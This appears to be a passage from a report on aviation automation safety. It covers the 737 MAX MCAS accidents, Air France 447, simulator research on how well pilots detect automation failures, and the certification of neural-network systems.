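### A more reliable part in a less safe system

When automation takes over a task, safety depends partly on how often the pilot catches its failures. In an invented example, a pilot makes a dangerous error in a task once in 10,000 flights, and a colleague catches 99 per cent of these errors, so one error per million flights gets through. Automation then takes over the task and fails only once in 100,000 flights. But the flight now has one pilot, who has less to do with the task and catches only 80 per cent of the failures, so two per million flights get through. The rate of uncaught errors has doubled, even though the automation fails a tenth as often as the pilot did.

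The calculation uses a short formula:

R = p × (1 − c)

The rate of uncaught errors is R = p(1 − c), where p is how often the pilot or the automation gets the task wrong and c is the share of those errors that somebody catches. Before the transfer, the pilot gets the task wrong once in 10,000 times and 1% of those errors go uncaught, so R is one in a million. Afterwards, the automation gets it wrong once in 100,000 times, but 20% of its errors go uncaught, so R is two in a million.

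The planner finds the break-even point by setting the new rate equal to the old one. The automation fails ten times per million flights and only one of those failures may get through, so the lone pilot has to catch the other nine, or 90 per cent. If the pilot can catch at most 80 per cent, the automation can fail no more than once in 200,000 flights, which makes it 20 times as reliable as the pilot it replaces. If it failed only once in a million flights, it would match the old rate without a backup.

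The formula still leaves out hazards that did not exist before the transfer, such as a wrong data entry or confusion about a mode. It also leaves out other people's mistakes that the crew used to catch while doing the task, such as a controller's wrong heading. A planner can add these as a further term, h:

R = p × (1 − c) + h

If the new hazards cause one uncaught error in every two million flights, which is half the old rate, the pilot must catch 95 per cent of the automation's failures to keep the total at the old rate. If they cause one per million, the pilot must catch every failure. If they cause more than that, the total will exceed the old rate even if the pilot catches every failure.

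A single catch rate can also hide large differences between situations. Suppose nine out of ten failures occur alone and the pilot catches 98 per cent of them, while one in ten sets off several alarms at once and the pilot catches only 20 per cent. The overall catch rate is about 90 per cent, roughly the break-even point. But if the manufacturer tested only failures that occur alone, it would measure 98 per cent and underestimate the rate of uncaught failures by a factor of about five.

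### What MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. During development, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls. Boeing changed the aircraft's aerodynamics and added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

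KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on the first MAX accident, gives two reasons for the software. It made the MAX handle enough like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch. Certification rules also did not allow the control column to become easier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall, and the software prevented this.

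Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser until the aircraft holds its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling on the column, which is called trimming. MCAS took over a small part of this task in manual flight, and the pilots became the backup if it trimmed wrongly, although neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS.

MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, it moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, and once the angle had dropped, it moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. If a sensor was stuck at a high reading, this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

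The aircraft had an angle of attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight. The two flight control computers were each connected to the sensor on their own side. MCAS ran on the left computer for the first flight after power-up, then alternated between the two with each flight. A warning was supposed to appear when the sensor readings differed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle of attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing concluded that the missing warning was not a safety problem and planned to correct it in the next software update.

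Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, with a limit of 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation. It later extended the function to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. According to KNKT, the stabiliser moved 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so a full 2.5-degree activation took just over nine seconds. Several activations could add up if the pilots didn't trim all the way back after each one.

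### Why Boeing classified the failure as major

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the investigations of both MAX accidents and examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified MCAS activating when it shouldn't as major for normal flight. The classification rested on four assumptions about pilots, which Boeing used for flight controls on all its models:

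- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- This does not require exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots immediately trim away any increased force on the column, or change the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions to reduce it.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

Boeing tested pilots' response to an unexplained trim movement in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In a real aircraft, that sensor would also trigger a false stall warning and make the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, so the pilots in the test had fewer alarms to deal with than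 a real crew likely would.

The two investigating bodies differ on how Boeing tested the larger movement. KNKT found that the simulator tests covered 0.6 degrees but never the full 2.5. The NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazards in a motion simulator after the change and left the hazard classification unchanged, but does not say how far the stabiliser moved. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations and decided that they were no worse than a single one, because pilots would trim back each time.

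Because an unwanted MCAS activation was classed as major, Boeing did not draw a fault tree for it. The classification also made a single sensor acceptable, and the sensor's record would easily have passed the numerical test. Boeing told KNKT that 737s had had 25 false or unexplained stall warnings during or shortly after take-off in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of angle of attack failures. That is about one in ten million hours, or one hundredth of the limit for a major condition. It is still a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic one, so the sensor was reliable enough only if pilots could be trusted to deal with the consequences of a failure.

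### Lion Air Flight 610 and the flight before it

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle of attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new one read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at lift-off and didn't stop. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

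The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and found that the left ones were wrong. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The crew had taken three minutes and 40 seconds to identify the problem. Afterwards the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings, but not the stall warning or the use of the cutout switches. The maintenance engineer in Jakarta did not find the faulty sensor.

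The following morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Flight 610. The stick shaker started again, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The first officer asked the controller how high they were. The captain called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer took about four minutes to find the checklist. Under the checklist, they were to compare the airspeed indicators once the aircraft was stable and in trim, which it never was. The controller gave them eight headings to fly, because the crew had reported a flight control problem without declaring an emergency.

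MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain kept trimming back and held the aircraft roughly level, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming it needed. The first officer trimmed too briefly each time. By the end, the force on the column had reached 103 pounds, although certification rules allow at most 75 pounds with both hands, and only briefly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

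KNKT notes that Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The captain of Flight 610 pulled back on the column less than two seconds after the first activation, and the previous crew reacted within two or three seconds, so the assumption about reaction time was reasonable, at least for the first activation. But the previous crew needed three minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was wrong. The mistake was to expect that pilots who reacted promptly would also trim away the force completely and repeatedly while dealing with everything else.

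### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

In an emergency directive issued nine days after the crash of Flight 610, the FAA described the effects of a false angle of attack reading and told pilots to move the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa four months later, on 10 March 2019. The NTSB based its account of the flight on the preliminary accident report.

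Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right sensor's. The captain's stick shaker started and a general caution alert came on. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly reversed this with electric trim, and MCAS activated again. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate they used them.

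This stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the electric trim the pilots needed to correct the stabiliser. They had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Two short nose-up trim inputs about half a minute before impact suggest that the motor was working again. Five seconds later MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground. All 157 people on board died.

The crew of Flight 302 found the right switches, but the aircraft still crashed. The safety assessment had counted on pilots to identify the failure and then either restore the trim before disconnecting the motor or turn the trim wheel by hand afterwards.

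Of the three flights, only the one to Jakarta landed safely. It had a third pilot in the cockpit and a captain who knew that the sensor had just been replaced. Three flights are too few to calculate how often pilots catch such a failure, especially since two of them involved the same faulty sensor. But if pilots handled it 99.99 per cent of the time, two losses in three flights would be almost impossible.

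### The recommendations of 2019

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response. It also pointed out that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly, without clear instructions on how to account for multiple alerts. Other aircraft could therefore have the same weakness.

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX wherever its safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unwanted control movement. The second asked for the same reassessment of all other US-certified airliners by their manufacturers. The new assessments should include every alert and indication that could accompany the failure. Where pilots might not respond as assumed, the manufacturer should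 change the design, the procedures or the training. The third recommendation asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators.

In two more recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop ways to test assumptions about pilots' responses, with help from industry and human factors experts, and then to make their use part of certification. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the qualitative methods were not very satisfactory. The NTSB thought that research since then had probably produced better methods.

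The last two recommendations were to set standards for equipment that shows pilots which action matters most when several alerts appear together, and then to require its installation. Such equipment could have raised the catch rate on the accident flights, for example by tracing the false stall warning and the disagreeing speeds to one sensor. But it would also be another piece of automation that could be wrong, and its failures would have to be included in the term h.

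### What has changed since

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high angle of attack, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. The design no longer depends on pilots repeatedly reversing MCAS's trim commands.

A US law passed in 2020 required the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA did so in its 2024 guidance, where it also tells manufacturers to consider changing the task or the equipment if the crew may not recognise a failure and respond in the time available.

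The regulation changed at the same time, but mainly for other reasons. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is mostly about latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. It limits designs in which a latent failure and one further failure could together destroy the aircraft. It also requires the aircraft to give pilots information about unsafe conditions so that they can act "in a timely manner", a phrase the FAA added at the request of Boeing and the Brazilian and Canadian regulators. The rule lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, all from before the MAX accidents.

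Aviation authorities also asked the development assurance and human factors committees of SAE, an engineering standards organisation, to work out how safety assessments should treat pilots. According to Neogi and colleagues, the two fields need to be joined because the standard procedure requires safety analysts to describe how each failure will affect the crew and how the crew will respond, but a separate human factors team supplies the evidence. A joint subcommittee has begun drafting reports on how the two groups should work together, starting with the stage where analysts identify failure conditions and rate their severity.

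As of May 2025, the industry had no well-established document on how to validate assumptions about the crew, or on what evidence is good enough. Manufacturers run simulator studies, but each follows its own internal process. Neogi and colleagues expect the gap to matter more as tasks move between pilots and machines in unfamiliar ways, because analysts won't have a long history of similar cockpits to rely on. For example, a manufacturer can look up how airline crews have dealt with engine failures, but not how a lone pilot will deal with a new automated agent.

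### How much the accidents prove against the numbers

A defender of the numerical method can argue that Boeing applied it badly. If Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have ruled out the single sensor without any calculation. Even a hazardous classification would have required a fault tree and, according to KNKT, would generally have meant using two sensors. The rules at the time also required the analysis to consider the warnings pilots would receive. The FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), said a single failure should not significantly reduce the crew's ability to cope. A test that included the stick shaker, the false readings and the full 2.5 degrees might well have changed the classification.

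The accidents also had causes outside the safety assessment. KNKT listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). Lion Air's engineer in Denpasar could not show that he had properly tested the replacement sensor, and the photographs he supplied were of another aircraft. The captain of the flight to Jakarta did not report the symptoms that would have revealed how serious the problem was. On Flight 610, the pilots coordinated poorly, and the first officer had a record of difficulty handling aircraft and finding the right checklist.

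This defence is convincing about the equipment, because the limits and the rule against single failures would have stopped the design if the classification had been right. It is much weaker about the classification itself. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and the FAA accepted the result. The method is fragile even when everyone follows the rules, because it lets an untested judgement about people relax a limit 10,000-fold. The crews' shortcomings don't answer this objection, since a backup has to work with the pilots and mechanics that airlines actually have.

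A planner still needs the calculation to decide whether one sensor is enough, but should repeat it with less favourable assumptions about the pilot. For MCAS, assuming no effective response from the pilot would have shown that one faulty sensor could destroy the aircraft. In the invented example, if the planner knew only that the lone pilot would catch between 70 and 95 per cent of failures, the calculation would give between 0.5 and 3 uncaught failures per million flights. The old arrangement let through one per million, so the planner couldn't say whether the transfer made flying safer until tests with pilots had narrowed the range.

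## Testing the pilot who is left to supervise

To find out how often pilots catch the automation's failures, researchers put them in a simulator, make something go wrong and measure what they do.

### Building a simulator test

If pilots take 20 seconds to notice a fault while the autopilot is on, the planner also has to know how long they take when flying by hand, so a test needs to compare the two. Usually each pilot flies both ways, so that differences in skill between pilots don't distort the result. The order varies from pilot to pilot because people improve with practice. A test can also include partial automation. In *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation*, 24 cadet pilots each flew an A320 simulator fully automated, with only the automatic thrust off, and by hand.

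Pilots are hard to surprise in an experiment because they expect something to go wrong. Researchers can give them a false reason for the study and mix the fault being tested with uneventful flights and decoys. The fault should also trigger every alarm it would trigger in a real aircraft. Boeing's simulator tests for MCAS did not reproduce all of those alarms.

Researchers then measure three things:

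- Workload: pilots rate how demanding the flight was, or they do a second task, such as answering radio calls, and the researchers see how much it suffers.
- Awareness: the researchers freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask where the aircraft is and what it will do next. Waiting until the end avoids the interruption, but pilots may then answer with hindsight.
- Detection time: a clock runs from the start of the fault until the pilot shows some sign of having noticed it.

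A test should measure how long a pilot takes to react to a fault and how long to identify it. The Lion Air crew who landed safely in Jakarta reacted within seconds but took minutes to identify the problem.

Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, put most of this into practice. They told 20 professional pilots that they were judging the realism of a simulated light twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot faced two gradual faults, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot, among four other flights. In one fault, the left engine lost power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice made the elevator, which controls the pitch of the nose, less and less effective. The autopilot compensated by moving the control column forward, which hid the problem from anyone watching only the flight path. After 92 seconds the column could go no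 further, and the aircraft would stall unless the pilot intervened.

Pilots noticed the engine failure after about 20 seconds on average, whether or not they were using the autopilot. They took an average of 70 seconds to notice the ice when flying by hand and 78 on autopilot, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These averages understate the difference. On autopilot, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Those two apparently noticed late because they had been correcting for the ice without realising it.

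### What 20 pilots can show

Simulator time is expensive and airline pilots are busy, so a typical study tests only 20 pilots, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 12 of the 20 catch a fault in time, the true catch rate could reasonably be from 36 to 81 per cent. Even if all 20 catch it, the true rate could still be 86 per cent.

In the invented example of the lone pilot, the break-even catch rate was 90 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that pilots do better than that, a manufacturer would need 29 pilots in a row to catch the failure. To support the 99.99 per cent that it implicitly assumes when it reclassifies a failure from catastrophic to major, it would need about 30,000 in a row, which no simulator programme could manage. Tests can therefore show that an assumption about pilots is wrong much more easily than they can confirm it.

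Forewarning makes this lopsidedness worse. After the first fault, pilots look out for the next one, so researchers can surprise each pilot only once. Poor performance by forewarned pilots, as in the experiment by Pizziol and colleagues, is a reason to worry about pilots who have had no warning, but good performance is much weaker evidence of how pilots would do on an ordinary night flight.

### Following a false alert

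Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong message, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid didn't report it. A closely related problem is complacency, in which people stop checking equipment because it has nearly always been right.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied both kinds of error with airline pilots used to computerised cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flights of five other indicators of a fire.

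An engine fire is urgent, and an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, so it may be sensible to respond quickly even if the alarm could be false. But pilots also tended to remember fire indications that the simulator had never shown them. If pilots believe they checked, an interview after the flight won't reveal that they didn't.

Mosier and colleagues also tried making some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though that may reflect the sort of people they were. These results give an airline little reason to expect that telling pilots they are accountable will help much.

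Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA, describes a simpler experiment that measured what people gain and lose by having an aid. In it, 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. About half had a computer aid that told them when to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

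| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| 6 that the aid missed | 59% noticed | 97% noticed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 35% resisted it | Received no instruction |
| All 100 | 89% correct | 84% correct |

The aid improved the students' total score. With it, they responded correctly to about 11 more of the events it announced properly, but to about six fewer of the other 12. If each lost response mattered twice as much as each gained one, the aid would do more harm than good. In a cockpit, the faults that a warning system misses could easily be the more serious ones.

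Too much trust doesn't fully explain these errors. The students with the aid guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still followed it. People can make such errors by not looking at the other instruments, by looking at them but discounting them, or by looking without taking in what they see. A clearer display may help with the first problem but do little for the other two.

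### Out of the loop

A pilot flying by hand works in a loop of observing, deciding, acting and seeing the result. Automation can leave the pilot outside this loop, and getting back in takes time. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that decides by applying stored rules. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide for themselves.

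Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to people passively receiving information instead of actively working with it. The effect depended on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that recovery also suffered when the automation had carried out the actions. A planner might therefore get different results from two equally reliable systems, depending on which part of the task each takes over.

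These laboratory tasks last minutes or hours. Airline pilots spend years with the automation, and their skills may change as well as their attention.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them how to steer, then by hand with only the basic instruments. A second pilot did what they asked but offered no other help.

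The pilots' scanning and handling had held up reasonably well, although only two of the 16 said that they at least sometimes practised with all the aids off. They had the most trouble when the aircraft was partly automated, and flying with an autothrottle seems to have been harder than flying entirely by hand. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions with the steering display and automatic thrust on, but on only two of 32 without them.

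The pilots did worse on thinking skills. Without the flight management computer, they had to use radio beacons and paper charts to work out where they were and what came next. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb-out without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune the beacons, but they had trouble keeping track of the plan. Four pilots, for example, read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Casner told Inside Science that keeping up this mental picture was "flat-out intellectual work".

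The researchers then disabled the automatic warnings and introduced three instrument faults. When one altimeter went wrong, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude, including all five who had not checked the other altimeters. In the hardest case, every airspeed indicator in the cockpit was wrong, and 15 pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Half the group resolved the problem after at most two warnings, but the others had between four and 13.

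The experiment didn't test the pilots before they had spent years with automation, so it shows which skills were weak but not whether they had declined. A decline is plausible, since in a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues cite, pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their handling skills but lost much of their grasp of procedures. The 747 pilots whose minds wandered most during the session also had the most stall warnings in the airspeed test. With 16 people, that link is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that pilots keep these skills by following what the automation does.

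### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. About eight minutes after the captain went to rest, leaving two first officers at the controls, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that sense airspeed, and the speed readings disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and soon after, so did the automatic thrust. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall.

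The pilot flying took over and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. The speed readings returned to normal within about a minute, but by then the pilots no longer understood what the aircraft was doing. The captain came back a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and couldn't work it out either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, and all 228 people on board died.

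France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew had never recognised the stall. Neither first officer had trained in hand-flying at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. The BEA also thought startle had contributed to the pilot's excessive control movements. Startle is a brief reflex, like flinching at a bang, whereas surprise arises when events contradict what someone expected and can last until they find an explanation. These pilots had to get over both while flying an aircraft that handled differently from what they were used to.

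The equipment made it harder for the pilots to work out what was happening. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The two sidesticks also moved independently, so the pilot monitoring could not feel how far the other was pulling back.

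The autopilot disconnected as designed, since it can't fly safely on airspeeds that disagree. But the blocked probes deprived the pilots of both the automation and some of the information they needed to fly without it. A planner who measures the catch rate with working instruments will therefore probably overestimate it for failures that begin with faulty ones.

Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in much the same way and continued safely, so the handover didn't make an accident inevitable. In the 747 simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots at least lowered the nose at the first stall warning. From those results alone, an experimenter might have predicted that an airline crew would struggle with false airspeed readings, but probably not that a crew would hold the nose up for most of the descent to the sea.

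### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Many researchers think that Air France 447 illustrates a general rule: the more a machine does, the better things go normally and the worse they go when it fails. They call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the rule and the meta-analysis on which they had built it in 2014. ("DOA" is the degree of automation.)

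The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over more stages of a task, or more of one stage. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by automation and by performance, then calculated how well the rankings agreed, from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical). The average was +0.51 for normal operation, so automation usually helped, but −0.34 for taking over by hand after a breakdown. Only nine experiments tested manual takeover, and five of them found that more automation made it worse.

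The effect looked far stronger when automation went beyond helping people understand the situation to choosing the action for them, with an average for recovery of −0.90 across that boundary. This is the most useful finding for a designer, but also one of the least well supported. The published figures for the separate experiments suggest that only two contributed to it, both by members of the team that carried out the meta-analysis.

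Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that the behaviour of complex technical systems is emergent, so nobody should expect to predict it from simple laboratory tasks. They then looked for the effect among professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The computer that guided them through each procedure did more of the work in some runs than in others. In every run, a relief valve stuck open and the crew had to deal with it. The crews' awareness improved as the automation increased, and the researchers found none of the expected effects on workload or on handling the failure.

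Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, while the automation under study kept working.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important, and a person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- Only eight crews took part, perhaps too few to reveal a difference.
- The crews themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.
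- The study didn't measure normal performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between normal operation and failure.

The first objection is weaker than it sounds. The stuck valve stopped the automated procedure from continuing, much as the blocked probes stopped the A330's autopilot, and people often have to take over from automation that is working. The objection about awareness is stronger, because a pilot who knows that airspeed matters but doesn't know the current airspeed has lost the part of awareness that an emergency requires.

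The researchers answered the point about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no effect on response time or performance. They also explained that the crews faced several growing problems at once, rather than just waiting for a valve to stick. This makes a large effect unlikely in that control room, but doesn't rule one out in a cockpit, where seconds can matter more.

Wickens and colleagues call the question open for complex workplaces, and that seems right. An average of −0.34 from nine experiments is too little to predict what will happen in a particular cockpit, and eight nuclear crews are too few to dismiss the risk. The experiment with 20 pilots doesn't clearly support either side, since the autopilot seemed to make the ice harder to detect but made no difference when the engine failed. The lumberjack effect is a good reason for a planner to run a test, but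 it is not a reliable basis for predicting the result.

### Poor at passive monitoring

People can monitor well without automation, as Skitka's students showed. Those without the aid noticed 97 per cent of the six critical events, in sessions with more than an hour of monitoring. Those who had the same gauges plus a computer that usually detected such events for them missed 41 per cent. This fits the 1951 Fitts report, which called humans poor *passive* monitors.

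Good design can give the pilot something to do or feel while monitoring. In the ice experiment, 13 of the 20 pilots kept their hands on the control column while the autopilot flew. They noticed the ice an average of 23 seconds sooner than the other seven. Two of the 13 didn't notice it until the stall, compared with six of the seven. The pilots chose whether to hold the column, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely to do it. But the column was moving under their hands, and most of the pilots who detected the ice in time said that movement was the clue.

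The column's movement did not help pilots notice the engine failure. Thirteen pilots had their hands on the column then too, but none mentioned its movement. Most saw the engine's manifold pressure drop on the display, perhaps because the autopilot had left them time to look. A designer therefore has to know how each fault will appear before choosing how to draw attention to it. Some newer airliners have controls that stay still while the autopilot flies, so they would need to alert pilots to ice in some other way.

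Displays can help in a similar way. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that the cockpit has to show what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but leads the flight into danger. In slides for NASA, Wickens likewise proposes transparency, or letting people see how the automation is working, to reduce the harm when it fails. For the iced-up aircraft, a message that the autopilot was running out of elevator control would have been more useful than an alarm at the stall.

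Changing pilots' tasks may help more than changing their displays. Pilots could estimate where to begin the descent before looking at the computer's answer, which would give them practice and help them notice a strange number. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring of this kind, but they doubt whether people can improve at watching automation that seldom fails. They also found that pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Airlines may be rehearsing the same few failures, which would not prepare crews for new ones.

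### What to report before relying on the pilot

A manufacturer that wants credit for the pilot's response should publish enough for someone else to judge whether the pilot had a fair chance. An average detection time is not enough, because a pilot who notices in ten seconds doesn't make up for another who notices too late. The test report should include:

- How many pilots corrected the failure in time, out of how many, with the range of true catch rates that fits the result.
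- How long the aircraft allowed them, and separate times for noticing, understanding and acting.
- The result of each pilot's first encounter with the failure, apart from any repeats.
- What the pilots knew beforehand, how recently they had practised, and how long they had been monitoring when the failure began.
- Which alarms and false readings came with the failure, and whether its cause also damaged the information the pilots needed.
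- How often pilots intervened when the automation was right. A crew that overrides a correct collision-avoidance manoeuvre is a hazard too.
- How the same kind of pilots did under the old arrangement.

For the ice experiment, such a report would first state that 12 of 20 pilots noticed the problem before the stall when flying on autopilot, compared with 18 of 20 when flying by hand. It would add that the autopilot reached its limit after 92 seconds, that only six of the 20 pilots suggested ice as the cause, and that the pilots did not use this cockpit in their daily work. A planner who needed 90 per cent of pilots to notice the problem could then see that pilots using this autopilot and display had not reached that rate.

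## Assessing automation that learned its task from data

Engineers wrote the rules that controlled the A320's spoilers and the 737 MAX's stabiliser, so investigators could read those rules afterwards and explain what the equipment had done. A neural network is a program that learns its task from data by adjusting many numbers, often millions. To build one that finds runways in camera images, for example, engineers collect images and mark the runway in each. A training program then adjusts the numbers until the network's answers match the marks.

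### No rule to check or to remember

Engineers normally develop aircraft software by breaking the requirements for the whole system into smaller ones, until a programmer can write code for each. Testers then check the code against those requirements. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that such a breakdown may not fully describe how a trained system behaves, because that also depends on its training data. For example, engineers can require a network to find the runway in 99.9 per cent of images, but they can't write down which patterns of pixels show a runway.

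Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that developers use machine learning mainly because they can't express the behaviour they want in logic that a person could follow. An assessor who insists on a complete specification is therefore asking for something that would have made the training unnecessary.

Without a specification, engineers also find it hard to tell whether a test result holds in conditions they haven't tested. Leyman could calculate what the A320's braking logic would do at any weight and speed, including combinations nobody had flown. A network that finds the runway at noon and at midnight, however, may still miss it at dusk. It may also fail after an airport repaints its markings, even though the aircraft has not changed.

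A pilot surprised by an altitude capture can learn the rule that caused it. But the images that a network gets wrong may follow no rule short enough to remember, in which case one surprise doesn't prepare the pilot for the next. Rushby's method doesn't help either, because it compares the automation's rules with the pilot's beliefs, and the analyst has no rules for the network.

Alves and colleagues point out that aviation has usually dealt with the limits of automation by handing control back to a human. That depends on someone recognising when the automation has reached its limit, which may be difficult with a neural network because its wrong answers can look exactly like right ones.

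### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a network examines ten images a second during the last minute of an approach and gets 99.9 per cent of them right. Over 1,000 approaches, it examines 600,000 images and gets 600 wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, most approaches contain at most one error, and the equipment can ignore a result that is inconsistent with those before and after it. But with the same accuracy, all 600 errors could come from a single approach over fresh snow, leaving the aircraft without a usable result for the whole minute.

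In the second case, the pilots can still avoid an accident if they notice the error and climb away. Whether they do depends on what else they can see, how much time they have and whether they have stopped checking after hundreds of good approaches. An accuracy test helps estimate the automation's error rate, p, in the formula for uncaught errors, but not the crew's catch rate, c, or the new hazards, h.

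### EASA's levels

EASA divides AI systems into four levels by how much a human still decides. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) lists the finer divisions within Levels 1 to 3. The table applies these divisions to an invented example, a flight that has to divert to another airport.

| Level | Role of the AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts records of past diversions |
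| 1A | Adds to what a person can perceive or work out | Highlights airports with good weather |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Ranks the airports, and the pilot chooses |
| 2A | Cooperates, with a human overseeing its actions | Enters the route to the airport the pilot chose |
| 2B | Collaborates on a shared problem | Proposes an airport and revises the plan when the pilot objects |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a human can override it | Diverts unless somebody intervenes |
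| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Lands after the only pilot has collapsed |

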